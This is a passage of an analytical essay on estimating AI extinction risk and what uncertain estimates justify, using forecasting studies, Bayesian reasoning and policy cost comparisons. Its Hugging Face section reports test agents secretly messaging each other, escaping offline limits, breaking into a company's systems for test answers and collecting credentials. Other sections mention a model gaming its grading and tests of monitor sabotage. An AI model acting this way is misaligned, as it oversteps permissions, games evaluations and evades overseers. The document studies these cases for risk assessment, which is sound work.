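The former defence secretary Robert McNamara thought luck had played a large part in avoiding nuclear war. Hellman accepts in a footnote that if McNamara was right, even a risk of 10% a year might need to be reconsidered. Observer selection effects make this harder to judge, because nobody could look back on a war that had killed everyone. Some therefore conclude that the absence of nuclear war is no evidence about the risk.

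A common reply uses a story by the philosopher John Leslie. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed being hit, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, a risk of 10% a year would have made it very unlikely that anyone would be alive today, so people's survival is evidence against a risk that high. The comparison works best for someone who was alive in 1945 and could have predicted their own death. It is more controversial for people born later, who might never have existed if there had been a war.

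For nuclear war, the answer matters less than it first appears to, because many people would probably survive. Scouras sees no credible scenario in which everyone dies, although the *Lancet* commission was less sure. Suppose a nuclear war would halve the number of people left to look back on the period. If the risk were 10% a year, only 0.04% of those looking back after 81 years would have seen no nuclear war. At 1% a year the share would be 61%, and at 0.1% it would be 96%. Someone who rejects Leslie's reasoning can therefore still rule out 10%, but the evidence favors 0.1% over 1% by about 1.6 to 1 instead of 2.1 to 1.

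The two sides would disagree completely on what can be inferred from survival about the odds of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, but the dispute hardly matters until somebody builds superintelligence.

### Were the optimists right, or did the warnings work?

Optimists can cite 81 years without nuclear war as proof that the pessimists were wrong, but pessimists can reply that their warnings led to treaties and safer procedures. The world's nuclear stockpile is now more than 80% smaller than at its Cold War peak. Fear may also have made leaders more careful. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers agreed to attack any Soviet missile site that shot down an American spy plane, but Kennedy held back when one did.

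Suppose a pessimist said in 1945 that the risk of nuclear war was 1% a year, and precautions then halved it. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be 67%, compared with 92% if an optimist's estimate of 0.1% a year were right. The peace is therefore only 1.4 times as likely on the optimist's estimate. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey expected six further policies to reduce the risk by half.

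But optimists attribute much of the absence of nuclear war to deterrence, which depends on the weapons that pessimists wanted to limit. The National Academies notes that experts still disagree about whether more nuclear weapons or better missile defences would raise or lower the risk of war. If experts don't know which precautions reduced the risk, they can't tell how dangerous the world would have been without them.

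Warnings that people ignored are a better test than warnings they acted on. Governments mostly ignored Snow's warning after 1963, and no bomb went off in the years he named, which counts against his forecast. The US nuclear regulator paid too little attention to the 1975 study's warning about small leaks and operators' mistakes, and the Three Mile Island accident followed. People who estimate the risk from AI could make their warnings easier to test by giving one probability if the precautions they recommend are taken and another if they are not.

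## How evidence from present AI systems should change an estimate

Until someone builds superintelligence, the only direct evidence about how it might behave comes from weaker AI systems. Companies release new ones every few months, and researchers test whether they deceive people, break rules or evade supervision. How much a result should change an estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't.

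### How far one result should move people

The likelihood ratio multiplies a person's odds. Someone who puts the risk at 5% has odds of 1 to 19. A result that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not changes those odds to 4 to 19, or 17%. The same result moves someone who starts at 0.4%, or 1 to 249, to 4 to 249, or 1.6%. The table shows how their estimates change with more independent results of the same strength.

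| Results seen | Starts at 0.4% | Starts at 5% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 5% | 5 |
| One | 1.6% | 17% | 16 |
| Two | 6% | 46% | 40 |
| Three | 20% | 77% | 57 |
| Four | 51% | 93% | 42 |

These two people agree about every result and calculate correctly, but the gap between their estimates grows until the fourth result. A long disagreement is therefore not a sign that one side is ignoring the evidence.

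In practice people also disagree about the ratio, and knowing what they predicted beforehand helps. Nothing can be more than 100% likely, so if a sceptic gave an event a 50% chance, the event can at most double the sceptic's odds of catastrophe. If the sceptic gave it a 5% chance, the event could multiply those odds by up to 20.

### Can people foresee their own changes of mind?

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith argues that people can sometimes reasonably predict which way new evidence will move them, though many think they shouldn't be able to. A person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election can be 99% sure that the next day's newspaper will raise that to 100%. The small chance of a fall to zero balances the large chance of a small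 rise.

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a coming AI model will be frighteningly clever, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 42%. Saying 10% today and jumping to 50% after trying the model would be a mistake, because they already expected it to be that clever.

Carlsmith admits to a similar mistake in his 2021 report. He estimated a 5% overall risk and a 65% chance that the relevant systems would be possible by 2070, which implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once such systems existed. He realised soon afterwards that he expected to be far more worried than that.

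The rule also limits how likely anyone should think it is that their estimate will rise. They should see at most a one-in-two chance that it will ever double, and at most a one-in-ten chance that it will ever rise tenfold. Thorstad, whose estimate is one in five million, should therefore see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will ever reach 0.2%. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

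A person with a low estimate can reasonably expect to become somewhat more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign after one mile that says so. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who expects human-level AI but thinks people will probably survive it is in a similar position. Their estimate should rise only slightly, though, and a jump from 8% to 50% would need some other explanation.

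One possible explanation is that the old estimate was wrong. Carlsmith advises people in that position to say "oops" and correct it, even if doing so makes them look inconsistent. Another possible explanation is that seeing a danger up close distorts judgement, as when someone afraid of flying becomes more certain of a crash after boarding the plane.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

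In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people write down what would change their minds about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks arguing with 11 researchers who were worried about AI. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. In the study, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years, so an AI takeover that left a large and prosperous population would not count.

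The sceptics' median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments may have had little effect.

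Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary saw the result as strong evidence against the worried side, because its long argument had not persuaded clever people with good forecasting records. The result is some evidence against that side, but such exercises often fail to change minds. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had tried an adversarial collaboration reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

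The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. The table gives the median answers for five of these.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance of the event | Their risk estimate if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of the event | Their risk estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
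| Developers disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group agree that alignment has a solution in principle | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

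The first question would bring the two sides closer together than any other, but only slightly. A typical pair began 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would narrow that gap by 1.2 points on average. Most of the narrowing would come from the worried participants lowering their estimates if evaluators found nothing. The sceptics said a positive finding would raise their estimate tenfold, but they gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

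Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. That is reasonable if those people are good judges, but it means evidence that convinces one group may not convince the other.

The participants didn't always agree on whether an event should raise or lower their estimates. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a year of world economic growth above 15% before 2070, ten said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower their estimate, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was close.

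The answers could also change with more thought. One question asked people to suppose that AI had killed many people in two events, the second deadlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the worried group's median risk estimate in that case was 37%. In a later version that allowed an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People's predictions of how evidence would change their estimates are therefore only rough.

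The groups were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the worried group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The median worried participant expected that AI would replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how long it would then take AI to become more powerful than people, how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

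### Finding better questions

Other questions might separate the two sides better. McCaslin and colleagues (2024) compared some questions from their interviews with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their probability of extinction. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much learning the answer to each question would change a forecaster's probability of extinction on average. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were about nine times as informative as those from the websites.

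The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. It provided about 6% of the information that a forecaster would get from learning whether AI causes extinction. A question about a bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test, by imitating a human in conversation, provided 0.27%. Questions about alignment and actual harm made up 40% of the interview set but 19% of the website set, which had more questions about how fast AI would advance.

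The factor of nine is uncertain because it comes from only eight raters, nearly all of them sceptical about the danger. It also measures how much forecasters expect to learn, and nobody yet knows whether they will change their estimates as they said they would. But the general finding makes sense. Optimists and pessimists can both expect AI to get better at tests, so a new record gives them little reason to revise their estimates. They are more likely to disagree about whether AI will do serious harm against its developers' wishes.

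### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Gowers mentions the incident in his essay on extinction risk. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but at first didn't know which model was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the agents were running on its models.

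OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well the company's models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. No human had told them to. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading system required more, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

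Several details support the pessimists. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the break-in was probably unauthorised and carried on anyway. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the whole group. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that almost any ambitious aim is easier with more resources. People also missed early warnings. An OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and getting online in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious this was.

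Other details are more reassuring. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI's account describes no attempt to copy the models to other computers or resist being turned off. Some agents refused to take part because they judged the break-in unethical. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT made such behaviour over 100 times rarer, and OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI has an interest in blaming missing safeguards, which are easier to fix than a model's aims, but METR and Redwood Research also investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

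Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that thousands of actions "do not make a rogue AI", and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. That distinction affects how much the incident should change an estimate. OpenAI gave models with strong hacking skills some tasks that no model had ever solved, and didn't monitor their reasoning. An optimist who knew this in advance might have put the chance of a serious breach at 40%. The breach could then multiply the optimist's odds of catastrophe by at most 2.5, which would raise an estimate from 0.4% to 1%, or from 5% to 12%.

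In forecasts made in 2023, the sceptics gave a 5% chance that by 2030 developers would disable an expensive AI system after it sought power, and the worried group gave 30%. OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the model, so this may already have happened, depending on how strictly one reads "disable" and "seek power". If it has, the result favours the worried group's understanding of AI behaviour by six to one. It favours their view of extinction by much less, because an AI that breaks rules to pass a test may still be far from killing anyone. The sceptics said such an event would raise their own estimate only to 0.2%.

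### The rest of the evidence from 2026

Faster progress than forecasters expected should mainly raise the estimates of people who gave low ones because they expected slow progress. The 2023 participants had considered a related event, that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave it a 20% chance and the worried group 10%. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The worried group's would be lower if it happened, at 20% rather than 24%. Neither group regarded mathematical ability as much of a sign of danger, so AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem gives them little reason to change their estimates. Faster progress still matters because it leaves less time to solve alignment.

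In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is modest evidence for pessimists' prediction that training would keep producing behaviour that developers don't want. But many of them also expected companies in a race to release such models anyway. OpenAI gave up a planned release, which is better evidence that it takes the tests seriously than a promise would have been. Someone who breaks the path to catastrophe into steps should therefore raise the probability that alignment is hard and slightly lower the probability that companies ignore warning signs, and the overall estimate may barely change.

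Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that its model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Both optimists and pessimists about extinction risk could have expected the gaming, because training that rewards high scores also rewards undetected cheating. The absence of sabotage favours the optimists only slightly, because a model with dangerous aims might also recognise a test and behave well.

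Like the forecasters' misses on AI progress, these cases of misbehaviour shouldn't all be counted as independent evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the model that gamed its grading may both have learned to pursue high scores by unintended means, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have had a similar fault. Publicity also biases the evidence, because news reports cover break-ins but not the millions of uneventful tasks.

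### Can a theory of hidden danger fail a test?

Critics complain that pessimists treat both good and bad behaviour by AI systems as confirming their view. Carlsmith, who is worried about AI, recalls a conversation from 2018 in which someone promised to accept empirical arguments for concern "but only a priori arguments for comfort". He replies that if empirical evidence can support concern, it can also support comfort.

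A passed test needn't lower an estimate by as much as a failed one would raise it. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of sabotaging its monitoring in a test if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and a 3% chance if it isn't. Sabotage would raise a 5% estimate of catastrophe to 26%, while good behaviour would lower it only to 4.2%. A pessimist can therefore reasonably raise their estimate a lot after a failed test and barely lower it after a passed one, but can't treat the passed test as further evidence that a catastrophe is coming.

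Each new AI model that proves harmless should slightly lower an estimate of the risk, and these reductions add up. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* discusses a similar case, a dispute about sending weapons to Ukraine. One theory gives each new type of weapon a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear attack, and the other gives it no chance. Someone who first thought the theories equally likely should still give the first a 48.5% probability after three new types of weapon and no attack. So three harmless AI models would be a poor reason to dismiss a warning that each new one carries a small risk. But after 100 harmless models, belief in a 2% risk per model should have fallen from 50% to about 12%.

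Good behaviour by present AI systems isn't evidence against a theory that predicts no visible trouble until an AI is strong enough to defeat humans. It isn't evidence for the theory either if optimists predict the same behaviour. The theory could be true, but its supporters would need some other reason to believe it, such as evidence about how training shapes an AI's aims.

Optimists can make the same mistake. They may conclude that an AI is safe if it passes a test, and that the testing works if it fails. Some worried participants in the 2023 study reasoned a little like this when they said they would be less worried if evaluators discovered dangerous abilities by 2030, because it would show that the evaluations were good. That is a legitimate view, but someone who holds it should become *more* worried if the evaluators find nothing.

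The worried group as a whole named developments that would reassure it, such as a language model that never describes violence, whatever anyone types, and still performs well at other tasks, with a sound theory to explain why. The group's median estimate of the risk would then fall to 8%, largely because such a model would show that researchers had learned to understand what they were building. The sceptics' median estimate would stay at 0.1%.

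## What uncertain estimates can justify in practice

In 2023, the sceptics and the worried researchers expected to learn little before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement about the danger, so people will probably have to make decisions about AI before it is resolved. How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. One way to check is to compare *expected* lives saved, which is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the reduction in the probability of losing them. The table makes this comparison for the 8 billion people now alive.

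| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved by cutting the risk by a tenth | Cost per life if the cut costs $10 billion | Expected lives saved by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3.2 million | $3,125 | 16 million |
| 1% | 8 million | $1,250 | 40 million |
| 20% | 160 million | $62.50 | 800 million |

The 0.4% is close to the superforecasters' median from 2022. The 20% is the worried group's 2023 estimate, though that estimate covered a somewhat wider range of catastrophes.

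All three estimates lead to the same decision about a cheap measure. Suppose governments could cut the risk by a tenth by spending $10 billion on testing and monitoring AI systems. Even at a risk of 0.4%, this would cost about $3,100 per life saved, and rich countries often spend millions of dollars to save one life through safer roads or workplaces. If the money cut the risk by only a thousandth, the cost would still be about $310,000 per life. So the size of the risk matters less here than whether the measure works at all, which people may know even less about.

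Halting AI development is a harder choice because it could also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and advanced AI might improve medicine enough to save many of them. Suppose a one-year halt would halve the risk of extinction but delay the new treatments by a year. If the treatments would prevent a tenth of all deaths, the delay would lead to about 6 million deaths, and the halt would be worth it at any of the three estimates. If they would prevent nearly all deaths, the delay would lead to about 62 million, and the halt would be worth it at 20% but not at 0.4% or 1%. The break-even risk is then about 1.6%, and serious forecasters have given estimates both above and below that. For a ten-year halt that also halves the risk, the break-even risk is about 16%.

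### Must developers show that AI is safe first?

Some people think the public shouldn't need an estimate, because developers should have to show that the risk is small. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save you five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge. You would refuse, because the jump has a 1% chance of killing you and the two family members beside you.

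Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the taxi driver's situation with an AI company's decision to release a more powerful model. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from the release, the possible benefits and harms are both vastly greater, and the company hasn't asked the people whose lives it may be risking. He thinks these differences call for even more restraint than the taxi driver should show, and that before releasing a model, developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small.

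Regulators already set limits on risk in other industries. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Staff at the US nuclear regulator proposed a target of at most one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years (NRC, 1997). US rules for airliners require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (FAA, 2024) defines as not expected to happen during the entire working life of all aircraft of that type.

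Estimates of extinction risk can be compared with the British limits because extinction would kill every individual. The figures below assume that the three estimates in the table cover the period to 2100 and that the risk is spread evenly over that period.

| Risk by 2100 | Risk per year | Compared with the British limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | about 1 in 19,000 | Below the unacceptable level, but over 50 times the broadly acceptable one |
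| 1% | about 1 in 7,500 | Slightly above the unacceptable level |
| 20% | about 1 in 340 | About 30 times the unacceptable level |

Even the low estimate would be too high for a British regulator to ignore. The limits also apply to accidents that most of the population would survive, so a stricter limit for extinction would be reasonable.

AI has no such limit. Companies mostly use *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions. These thresholds don't specify how likely harm is. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that because society has never agreed on a tolerable risk from AI, developers can use the language of safety engineering without meeting its standards.

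The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue. His own is 2%, because he hopes AI will save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying a number like this to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

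Häggström doesn't think companies can currently show that the risk is small, because they can't test a model in every situation it will meet and it might behave well only in tests. If he is right, requiring proof of safety would in practice halt the development of more capable systems. Someone would still have to decide whether the drawbacks of a halt were acceptable.

### What waiting costs

The taxi example is persuasive partly because the passengers gain so little. If one of them were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, a 1% risk might be worth taking. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks humanity's position is closer to the heart attack case. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die, and superintelligence might cure ageing.

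His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, about what they would have if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it gives people more years on average when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *p* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

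That model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk each year. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
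| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The pace of safety research affects the best date for deploying advanced AI about as much as the starting risk does. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous, because researchers can then study it directly. He therefore favours developing such a system quickly and then possibly pausing before full deployment.

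These results depend heavily on how much people value future years. In the model without discounting, a 50% risk that safety research can't reduce is worth taking at once, but if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, it is never worth taking. Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would wait longer. But delay also prolongs exposure to other dangers that superintelligence might remove, such as engineered pandemics. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, while AI carries a 5% risk that research cuts by a tenth each year. In the first year, waiting removes 0.5 percentage points of AI risk and adds only 0.1 points of other risk. Waiting stops being worthwhile after roughly 15 years, when the AI risk has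 fallen to about 1%. For the same 5% risk and rate of progress, the best wait in Bostrom's table is zero. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed AI against other dangers in a similar way and was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

A model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which weighs extinction against economic growth, gives a far stricter limit. Its hypothetical planner accepts a one-off risk of extinction only below 0.28%, and would give up 87.5% of the world's consumption every year to avoid a 10% risk. No government would do that, just as none would knowingly accept a 97% risk. But the limits of 0.28% and 97% differ by a factor of nearly 350, while the survey medians, from 0.38% to 25%, differ by a factor of about 66, so people who agreed on the probability could still disagree completely about what to do.

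In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and gives too little weight to what people actually want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* correctly points out that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, but this doesn't show that they are right to do so.

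Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. If everyone had a veto, nobody could carry out any large project, so Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This would be fairer than leaving the decision to a few companies, but old or seriously ill people have more to gain from an early launch, and a majority of younger, healthier people could still outvote them.

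A halt could also increase the danger. Bostrom lists many ways this might happen. For example, research might move to less careful countries or secret military programmes. Faster computers might accumulate during the halt, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A halt that came too early might also make people less willing to accept one later. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and they are no easier to estimate than the probability of extinction.

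### Tiny chances of enormous harm

If a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, releasing it kills 8,000 people on average. Häggström thinks that figure deserves serious weight, but he is reluctant to forbid the release on that basis alone. He hesitates because the same reasoning can justify almost anything if the stakes are large enough, as in Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists, because the possible reward is infinite.

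Counting future people makes the problem worse. Bostrom once estimated conservatively that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, which raises the 8,000 expected deaths to 10 billion. With his larger estimates, which include people living in other galaxies, even a probability of 1 in 10³⁰ can mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. Taking such calculations literally would therefore rule out crossing streets.

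Tiny probabilities can also support arguments against a ban on AI. Enforcing a worldwide ban presumably has at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a permanent global dictatorship. Someone who argues for a ban because of a remote chance of extinction has no good reason to ignore this risk.

A 1% risk of extinction isn't tiny, and people insure their homes against fires that are less likely. At that level, the case for caution doesn't depend on future generations or on enormous numbers. The worry about acting on tiny probabilities applies mainly to people who would still want drastic action if the risk were one in a billion.

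Narayanan and Kapoor also raise it about higher estimates, because they don't think forecasters can tell 1% from 0.01%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures, perhaps including a halt to AI development. At 0.01%, halving the risk would save 400,000 expected lives, which is a lot but not enough to justify the one-year halt described above.

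### Policies for people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better protection of hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks is a good example, because human hackers already attack them. Faster detection of new diseases would help against natural outbreaks as well as engineered ones. People who disagree about the risk of extinction can support both measures.

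But this rule excludes any policy that is worthwhile only if the risk is high. If the risk is 20%, governments that adopt only the policies everyone can support may leave most of that risk in place. Yudkowsky and Soares would say, for example, that better-protected hospitals won't stop a superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, while Häggström puts it on the developers. When the evidence is this poor, whoever has the burden of proof loses, so choosing who bears it decides the outcome. It seems better to me to require more evidence for measures with greater downsides. A company that wants to release an unmonitored agent with strong hacking skills should have to justify it, and so should a government that wants to stop all AI research for ten years.

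### The cost of being wrong

Mistakes in either direction cost lives, but not equally. The table compares two halts, each of which would halve the risk.

| Halt | Lives lost by halting if there was no danger | Net expected lives lost by not halting if the risk was 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One year, when AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 794 million |
| Ten years, when AI would prevent nearly all deaths | 620 million | 180 million |

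For the one-year halt, failing to act on a real danger does about 130 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm. Someone who thought there was only a 1% chance that the pessimists were right, and otherwise no danger, should still support it. For the ten-year halt, acting on a false alarm does more harm than failing to act on a real danger. Governments could end a halt early if the danger turned out to be small, but nobody can reverse extinction. That favours caution, as does any concern for future generations, but the deaths of patients waiting for a cure would also be irreversible.

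High stakes don't justify raising the probability estimate. The number of lives in the calculation already accounts for the stakes, so raising the probability "to be safe" counts them twice. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 1% but says 10%. Halving the risk would save 40 million expected lives, but their listeners would calculate 400 million and might support a measure expected to kill 300 million people. For the same reason, someone who fears a needless halt to AI development shouldn't understate the risk.

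A forecaster who is unsure whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, and thinks the two equally likely, isn't exaggerating by using their mean of about 5%.

### The companies' warnings in court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits used AI companies' own statements about the danger in a lawsuit in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. Their case relies on California's law against unfair business practices.

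Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. It quotes Amodei's 25% correctly, though that figure isn't an estimate of extinction alone. The figure is useful to the plaintiffs because a company can't easily dismiss its own chief executive's estimate as alarmism, but that doesn't make the estimate well founded.

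Besides relying on such estimates, the plaintiffs describe harm that AI agents have already done, such as the break-in at Hugging Face and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge could rule on those incidents without deciding how likely extinction is.

Eight states that sued OpenAI in October have asked for a narrower order. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), it would bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Like Häggström's rule, the order requires no estimate of the risk. But a court would have to decide what counts as ensuring alignment, and no developer yet knows how to ensure it for a superintelligence.
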